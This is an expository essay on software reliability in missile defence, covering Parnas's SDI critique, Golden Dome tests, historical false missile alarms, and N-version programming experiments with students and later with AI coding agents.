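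Parnas's views on specifications came from experience. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program with the best academic methods, so they could compare the two versions. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. It showed that a team can write a complete and precise requirements document for military software. But the team struggled to make the decisions that such a document records, and often could not make them until they could "play with the system". Engineers who have already built something similar know most of the answers, but nobody had built anything similar to SDI's battle management.

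### Replies from Stanford and from the panel

Commander James Offutt, an SDIO official, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He said the programme existed to find better ones, and that he was convinced computer simulation could provide realistic testing.

A fuller reply came from the circle of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), argues that no law of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be. Many programs already handle emergencies that are too dangerous to stage as a test. Engineers could simulate conditions harsher than a real war and prove parts of the software correct. AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching was about as long as the ten million instructions predicted for SDI, and it worked when AT&T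 turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The draft also argues that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

The point about laws is correct, but Parnas did not rely on such a law. He argued that nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the program, which could be true even if it happened to work. The AT&T example does count against him, because it shows that a very large program can work the first time. But AT&T knew what a telephone call looked like, callers were not trying to defeat the exchange, and engineers could repair it soon after a failure.

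The drafters also described SDI's computer requirements as "completely unknown", since they depended on sensors and weapons still being researched. They took this to mean that the critics had nothing definite to criticise. Parnas started from much the same lack of knowledge but concluded that nobody could write a trustworthy specification. A later draft in McCarthy's files, *Statement on SDI* (1985), proposes gathering better evidence by counting how many failures, delays and cost overruns in past space and military programmes were due to software. It suggests that hardware caused most of them, but attributes this impression to newspaper reading. Such a count would also mostly cover systems that people had used and repaired many times.

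After Parnas left, the panel continued its work, meeting for 17 days that summer. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed with much of his case. The panel expected all large software to contain errors, ruled out a breakthrough that would produce ten million lines of error-free code, and accepted that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. It still thought the software was feasible if SDIO chose the right overall design.

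Contractors had been designing sensors and weapons first and planning to add the software later for less than 5 per cent of the cost. Their plans stayed close to a sketch in an earlier government study, which had warned that it was not a design manual. The sketch had become the baseline by default because the military had not stated its operational requirements. In that sketch, every sensor and weapon shared information about every target, and keeping it all consistent would have required very complicated software.

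The Eastport Study Group preferred small battle groups of satellites that could fight independently, each using its own sensors and passing only summaries up the chain of command. This would make the software simpler, but SDIO would need more weapons because, without tight coordination, two platforms would sometimes shoot at the same missile. The group's preliminary analysis and simulations indicated that this would take only about 20 per cent more shots in the boost phase.

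Independence also offered a solution to the testing problem. If battle groups barely interact, engineers can test one thoroughly and infer how a hundred will perform. The group compared this with how the United States judges the reliability of its nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can assume a similar proportion will in war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

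The comparison works better for attack than for defence. If 80 per cent of 1,000 American missiles reach their targets, retaliation has succeeded, but a defence that stops 80 per cent of 1,000 incoming warheads still lets 200 through. Three successive layers that each stopped 80 per cent would let only eight through, provided the layers failed for unrelated reasons. If the designers of all three layers shared a mistaken belief about Soviet warheads, the layers would fail together. The group recommended using different suppliers and designs so that one error would not recur everywhere. This helps with programming mistakes, but it helps less when all the suppliers lack the same facts.

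Some coordination would also remain during midcourse, when the system would have to set priorities among targets so that too many warheads did not converge on one area. The group admitted that this would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation. It wanted several independent simulators that could be checked against each other, and "red teams" to invent attacks. It also wanted SDIO to build prototypes to discover the specification, because "the government does not know exactly what it wants".

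### The Office of Technology Assessment and the shrinking objective

Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whether SDI's software was feasible. OTA's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had compiled the Eastport report. The foreword to OTA's *SDI* (1988) called dependable software for an advanced defence "a formidable challenge" because it would be difficult to test realistically.

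Accounts of the study's conclusion vary in strength. Before the public version came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that OTA had concluded the system would likely "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. When the study was released in June, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) wrote only that the software might fail in its first use. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding, described it as a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure. That is well short of proof that the system could not work, but it is a severe criticism of a defense against nuclear weapons.

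By then the objective had changed as well. SDIO was planning three phases, and only the last was meant to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The first was meant to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. OTA estimated that this first phase might destroy between a few warheads and a modest fraction of them. The Eastport Study Group had also expected early versions to add uncertainty instead of giving near-perfect protection, and the Stanford draft's remark about deterrence is consistent with that aim.

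Much of the disagreement was therefore about the requirement, R. A defence that only has to complicate Soviet planning can tolerate many software errors. Parnas was judging the software against the goal Reagan had stated, under which a single bad failure could lead to the destruction of several cities. His critics had good arguments for a less ambitious system, but its buyers would still have needed to know how limited its protection would be.

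The public version of OTA's report lacked its last three chapters because the Defense Department would not agree to their release. Those chapters covered countermeasures and attacks against the defence, and so dealt with the domain assumptions that mattered most. OTA complained that withholding them stifled public debate and hid only what an adversary already knew.

### What better tools can change

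Some of Parnas's claims depended on the tools of his time. Researchers have since proved the correctness of programs far longer than 500 lines. Modern artificial intelligence mostly learns from examples instead of following rules taken from experts, so his complaint about piling up rules no longer describes it well. Computers are now fast enough for engineers to run enormous numbers of simulated battles, as the Eastport Study Group hoped, and to find crashes and missed deadlines that testers in 1985 would not have caught.

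Other claims were about missing knowledge, and tools affect these much less. Proving a longer program correct still requires a specification. A million simulated battles can all share one false assumption about enemy missiles. A learning system needs examples of what it will meet, and an opponent has good reason to hide its best decoys. Intelligence work and observation of test flights can provide some of the missing knowledge, but they cannot reveal a choice that the opponent has not yet made.

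The length of the war, by contrast, follows from how fast missiles fly, and programming methods cannot change it.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revived the goal with an executive order for the system now called Golden Dome. Lamb summarises its purpose as protecting the United States and its allies against ballistic missiles, hypersonic gliders, cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, from any adversary and at any time. Trump originally said it would be nearly 100 per cent effective and take three years. This R is even wider than Reagan's, which covered only nuclear weapons.

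Nine companies are building Golden Dome's command-and-control software, which collects sensor data and matches weapons to targets. They demonstrated it live early in 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*, the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, called the result "comparable" to the systems the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had.

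Two larger tests have taken place. Guetlein has said little about the first, in autumn 2025, except that it hit its target and supported the programme's approach to command and control. The second was in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026) reports that the defences faced drones and cruise missiles. It quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the system "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" the threats. Guetlein said the range had never had so many threats in the air at once, and that the Missile Defense Agency had met every objective he set.

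His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to stress both over long distances. Checking that data from one radar reaches another service's launcher in time is mostly verification. It is worth doing because Parnas expected trouble wherever independently changing systems connect. Validation is a separate matter, and for that a test range can satisfy some of his conditions much more fully than others.

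| Parnas's condition | What a range test can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Know the enemy's weapons | Fly copies of weapons that are already known | Weapons and decoys that the enemy changes or holds back |
| Test under realistic conditions | Come close for a raid by drones or cruise missiles | A massed nuclear attack |
| Keep working when parts are lost | Switch off radars and links on purpose | Which parts an enemy would actually destroy |
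| Meet every deadline | Add targets until the software slows down | The size and timing of the worst attack |
| Integrate parts that keep changing | Repeat the test after each change | Interactions that no test happened to trigger |
| Repair faults found in use | Fix them before the next test | Faults that first appear during a nuclear attack |

Golden Dome has its best prospects against drones and cruise missiles. Armed forces can buy or copy these weapons, fly them in large numbers and see what gets through. Wars also provide real attacks, and programmers can fix the software after each one. This is the trial and error that Parnas thought essential, so his argument is much weaker for these weapons.

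It still applies to long-range nuclear missiles. By Lamb's account, the existing American defence against them, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has had only 20 intercept tests in 24 years and failed about half of them. The successful tests took place in similar lighting, no test involved a salvo of warheads, and apparently none included complex countermeasures. Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence, considers an effective shield against such missiles unachievable for the foreseeable future. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, think Golden Dome is the right programme and the threat is real, but they too believe people are neglecting its hardest problem, deciding what to shoot at.

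Guetlein's claims are narrower than Hegseth's. According to Aerospace America (2026), he said that both tests showed the equipment would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed", and that White Sands was "a fraction" of what the programme must deliver in 2028. By limiting his claim to current designs, Guetlein concedes Parnas's first point, since the threats may be designed differently by 2028. The programme plans a more complex test in 2027, though Guetlein warned in August that work would stop without new money from Congress.

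It also matters who chooses the test and judges the result. The Pentagon has an independent office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) quotes sources who say Hegseth cut the office back partly because it planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing. The office did not oversee the June test. Guetlein told reporters that a "separate entity" leads validation in close coordination with the office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The public evidence so far consists largely of the programme's leaders reporting that it met objectives they set and have not published, though the arrangement may turn out to be rigorous.

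A test range can also give a misleading idea of how much time people will have to make decisions. In September 2026, Guetlein said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect that people will not have time to decide on each shot. Lamb uses a 2003 study's timetable for hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. It allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to calculate a first trajectory, and then another 30 to work out whether the rocket is an attack, a test or a satellite launch.

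## False alarms in missile warning systems, 1960 to 1983

A missile warning system should report every attack and nothing else. But its program can only compare sensor data with what its designers expected from a missile, so it relies on the domain assumption that nothing else looks the same. In four well-known false alarms between 1960 and 1983, that assumption or a similar one about the system's own data was wrong, and the crews on duty had minutes to decide whether they were seeing an attack.

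### Moonrise at Thule

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US Air Force revived a shelved plan for radars that would watch for missiles coming over the North Pole. It wanted the radars, named the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), to give at least 15 minutes' warning. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, reports that the written requirement also called for the design to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the requirement did not mention the moon.

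The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. Its antennas sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and roughly where it would land. On 5 October the moon rose into the lower fan. The echoes set off a level five alarm, the highest at the time, at the Colorado headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD).

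A radar finds distance by timing echoes. An object at the edge of Thule's range, 2,500 nautical miles away, returns an echo in about 0.03 seconds, whereas the moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and if the computer measures the delay from one of those, the moon appears close. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the echoes looked just like those from much nearer missiles. The designers had assumed that anything returning a strong echo was near enough to be a missile. Nothing in the histories suggests that the program broke its specification. Smith saw no reason to think a formal proof would have revealed the problem.

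Smith's account of why the alarm was dismissed is less reliable. He writes that an informal conference dismissed it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. His notes trace the story to a 1972 book based on newspaper reports. Ray gives a different reason, as does *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. The computer had predicted no impact points, so NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Ray adds that the moon took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one. A missile with a total flight time of only 33 to 46 minutes would have got there far sooner.

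Neither history mentions Khrushchev's visit, though it may well have come up. Both also omit the bombers waiting on runways in *Time*'s version and the "99.9 percent" certainty of attack in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Official historians had some reason to make the night sound orderly, but the lack of impact points is a specific technical detail, and it explains the quick dismissal better than Khrushchev's visit does.

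The full design for Thule included radars that would track individual objects and so reduce false alarms, but the Air Force left them out of the first phase to stay within its budget. Thule got its first tracking radar in 1961. Meanwhile, engineers removed sources of false alarms one at a time, after each had caused trouble. They stopped lunar echoes from reaching the computer, but then passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused false reports, followed by satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans.

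### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD was testing software on the 427M, the computer system that also processed its live warnings, and simulated attack data from the test got into the regular display.

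Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Smith repeated a version of this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story a distortion, because data from the test software had "inexplicably" reached the live display without anyone mixing up tapes. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he was unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

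The designers had assumed that attack data in the warning computers would come from sensors. The display software seems to have worked correctly, since it received data describing an attack and displayed them. The data were convincing by design, because a good test of warning software needs a realistic simulated attack.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. It says doubt set in after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, but the fighters and command post still took off.

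The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government for Congress, judged the November failure preventable. NORAD had known that testing on the live system was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built an offsite test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### Zeros that turned into twos

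NORAD constantly sent messages over its lines to other command posts, because a broken line might otherwise go unnoticed until an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these routine messages used the same circuits and format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles.

Each routine message tested almost the whole path that a warning would take, from the equipment that composed it to the screen that displayed it. A simpler test signal might have got through on a line that would have garbled a real warning. However, a message reporting no missiles differed from one reporting an attack by only a few digits.

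In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. The fault randomly changed some zeros to 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200. In common binary codes, a single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2.

An error check should have caught the corrupted missile count. The sender calculates a number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. In a simplified example, the check is the remainder when the missile count is divided by 7. For 000 the remainder is 0. If a fault on the line changes the count to 200, the receiver calculates 4, compares it with the attached 0 and rejects the message. But if a device along the way removes the check, corrupts the count to 200 and then attaches a new check of 4, the two numbers match and the receiver accepts the message.

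NORAD's system had roughly this weakness. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the system removed and restored its simple checks as messages passed between its parts. Besides this missing protection, Brown blamed the chip and the NORAD crew's inability to see what they were sending. The crew assumed that the other command posts' screens matched their own. Brown thought fixing any one of the three causes beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner.

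This alarm, unlike the one at Thule, began with a fault in the implementation, because the chip did not do what its makers intended. But GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and a program can lack such a check and still meet its specification if nobody specified the check. The design assumed that equipment would not alter a message between one check and the next.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a standard precaution against losing the bombers on the ground. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning of submarine launches.

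Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The last two signs were there by luck, because the fault was random. The simulated attack of November 1979 had been much more coherent.

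The Pentagon's duty officer still called a more senior conference, to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under the standing rules, the call also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault came back, false warnings reached SAC, and bomber crews started their engines again. The offsite test facility did not begin work until September.

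NORAD then changed the routine message so that it reported only the state of the line and contained no missile count. It installed alarms to alert its own crew whenever a real warning went out. Its engineers also added an end-to-end cyclic redundancy code, a stronger check that catches bursts of errors. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews. In July, Brown reported that the suspect chip would not fail again under test, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The repairs, however, did not depend on knowing exactly why the chip had failed.

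### Petrov and the Oko satellites

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket exhausts. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against the blackness of space. On 26 September 1983 the system reported one launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre outside Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm.

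The usual explanation is that the sun, a satellite and high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle partly to avoid such reflections, and had assumed that a bright spot in that position meant a rocket. If the explanation is right, the program probably met its specification, as at Thule. The evidence is weaker than for the American alarms because much of it comes from memoirs and interviews from years later.

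Petrov said afterwards that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was right that the alarm was false, but his first reason was an assumption about the enemy that could have been wrong in a real attack. Soviet leaders feared a "decapitating" strike on the political leadership and the central control systems, and a small first wave might have looked much like what he saw.

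Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, was responsible for reporting attacks and had no authority to order a launch. Had he reported an attack, his superiors might have doubted it too, though they would have had less time than he did. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore overstates his role when it says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching.

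### How far the "human safeguards" can be trusted

Many officials found these episodes reassuring. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data in June 1980 and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step. But GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis".

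People judged all four alarms correctly, with help. In June 1980, officers could dismiss the warning because engineers had given them other data to compare it with, sent directly from satellites and one of the radars to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing the faulty device. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so the same natural phenomenon is unlikely to fool both.

That comparison can also mislead. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real missiles alongside the false ones. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan makes a similar point about Soviet tests and periods of high tension, when officials might have been quicker to launch bombers or do something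 worse.

The time available to respond also varied, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine launch off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, told his superior that the call about the alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

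By Robert Gates's later account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and its fault turned zeros into 2s, which could explain 2,200 but not 250.

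Most American officers also had good reason to expect a false alarm. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. None of these concerned an actual attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have been right every time, so the record is not evidence of how well officers would recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater saw "an air of confusion" after the June alarm and asked whether the crews could have coped if a real attack had followed the false data.

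In Moscow, by contrast, senior military, intelligence and political figures feared a Western first strike in 1983, to varying degrees, as Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show. Petrov still doubted the warning on his screen, so his case is the best evidence for human judgement among the four cases. But people who expect an attack may also trust a wrong identification, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003.

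Four false alarms that ended safely are a very small sample. Even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear launch, the chance of all four ending safely would have been about two in three. The alarms were not equally dangerous, so no single figure applies to them all, but the example shows that four safe outcomes do little to rule out a serious risk. The sample is also biased, because an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD's system was still producing false events after the repairs.

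The precautions were themselves risky because the other side could see some of them. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, and so on in a chain. An official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a strike killed or cut off its leaders. If contact was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could send the launch orders. They would have far less outside evidence than SAC had in June 1980.

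## Twenty-seven programs from one missile-launch specification

In June 1980, officers could reject NORAD's false warnings partly because two different kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, had detected nothing. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, attempts to protect software in a similar way. Several teams separately write programs from one specification. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter adopts the majority's output. If one team's program is wrong, the others should outvote it.

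Safety-critical systems used the idea by the mid-1980s, as Knight and Leveson (1986) noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Some researchers also expected to save money on testing, since each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

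All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people working alone on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes.

### What independence is worth

Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

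Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on one in 100 of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program still fails once in 10,000 cases, but the two fail together once in a million cases (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100), a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. If the two programs contain exactly the same mistake, they fail together once in 10,000 cases, so the second program adds no protection.

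Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain the effect in general terms. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the programmers have never exchanged a word. For any given input, let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Then, for two programmers picked at random,

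P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. In the example with hard inputs, that term is one in 100 million, and the variance makes up nearly all of the one-in-a-million total.

### The launch interceptor problem

Knight and Leveson chose a task for which engineers might want several versions of a program. The task came from an aerospace company and was part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Another input, a 15-by-15 table, specifies which conditions to combine and whether to join them with "and" or "or". The program fills in a second 15-by-15 table with true and false values, reduces it to a list of 15, and signals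 a launch only if all 15 are true. Counting the table, the list and the decision, it produces 241 results.

Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that the Research Triangle Institute had run into when it used the same problem in an earlier experiment. They gave it to 27 students in advanced computer science classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, and each student wrote a program in Pascal. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everybody received the answer.

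The students had 15 worked examples for debugging and could add their own tests. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program was given a different set of cases, because a common set might have filtered the same mistakes out of every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases in the earlier experiment. They counted a case as a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong or the program crashed. Every case represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about 20 years of service.

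Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The average was about 700 failures in a million cases, and the worst program failed 9,656 times. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

But the failures often coincided:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
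| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate and calculated the probability P that two or more versions would fail on the same input by chance. Over n cases, the expected number of coincidences is nP. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at 127, against the 1,255 that occurred. The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations, where K is the observed number:

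z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, three or more would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

A shared teacher or classroom cannot explain this, because every common fault Knight and Leveson found involved versions from both universities. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

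### Cosines, straight lines and special cases

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code. Some were ordinary slips, such as when one programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j], so the program combined the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another. The program still passed the 200-case acceptance test, but the fault then caused 1,297 failures in the million test cases.

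The shared faults were generally subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.0005 radians differ by less than one part in a million, so the comparison can treat the angles as equal even though one is twice the other.

Another shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to pick a point and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if the chosen point is at one end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. But whenever the second version failed, the first did too.

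Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, and none to the specification. The follow-up study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found a further cause. Some programs failed on the same inputs although their mistakes appeared unrelated. Certain special cases in the input were hard to handle in several parts of the solution, so two programmers could mishandle the same case in different places, and teaching them more geometry would not prevent this.

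### How much voting helped

The programs did not fail independently, but voting among them still reduced errors. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for groups of three versions, compared with 700 in a million for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been about one in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, instead of the several hundred expected in theory.

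The benefit also depended on which programs were in the group. Any trio containing both version 8 and version 20 would have had at most one correct program on the 323 inputs on which both failed. Version 8 alone would have done at least as well as such a trio.

Voting also does not protect against a wrong specification. Three programs that correctly implemented the A320's braking specification would all have kept the thrust reversers locked at Warsaw.

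### The critics from UCLA

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that N-version programming is a disciplined development process and that Knight and Leveson had tested something else. Avizienis dismissed their numbers as measuring a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph thought 200 acceptance test cases were far too few for life-critical software. The critics also thought a six-page specification was too small to leave room for diversity. They pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs and a 64-page specification, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

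Knight and Leveson replied that the acceptance test was never meant to replace the students' own testing, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. UCLA had also used students, and its specification was longer largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which leaves programmers less room to differ. Although only one pair of faults was identical, they objected that counting identical faults is the wrong measurement, because a voter compares outputs and two quite different faults can cause wrong outputs on the same input.

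Their best evidence came from a NASA experiment in which Kelly took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions from one specification, using a method close to UCLA's. On average, single versions failed in 0.6 per cent of cases and groups of three failed in 0.02 per cent. Again, the failures were not independent.

Some of the criticism is still valid. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of outside programming experience. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group did share several faults with others, but this is only one case. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites later work with human programmers in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner process drastically reduced coincident failures. The UCLA group was probably right that process affects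 how often versions fail together. But the group did not show that a good process makes the failures independent, which designers need to know before they can multiply the failure probabilities. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, not that N-version programming was useless.

### Forty-eight programs from AI coding agents

N-version programming was always expensive, because three teams cost about three times as much as one. AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code, have largely removed this obstacle. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents the 1986 specification word for word. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance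 test. Most of the rest produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The z value was 29, lower than in 1986 but still far higher than chance would explain.

One mistake accounted for most of the overlap. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie nearly in a line. A circle of radius 1 encloses them, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. If the permitted radius is 3, a program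 that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points don't fit.

Changing the programming language did little to help. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for a smaller group of faults, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle. The circle mistake looks more like the cosine mistake of 1986, in that many programmers get the geometry wrong even though the specification is clear.

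They also report that voting was useful. When they formed every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The improvement in the average is less impressive than it looks, because the worst program alone contributed more than half of the 387. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting was very good at outvoting one bad program but could do little about a mistake that many programs shared. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as the 429 on which at least two programs failed together.

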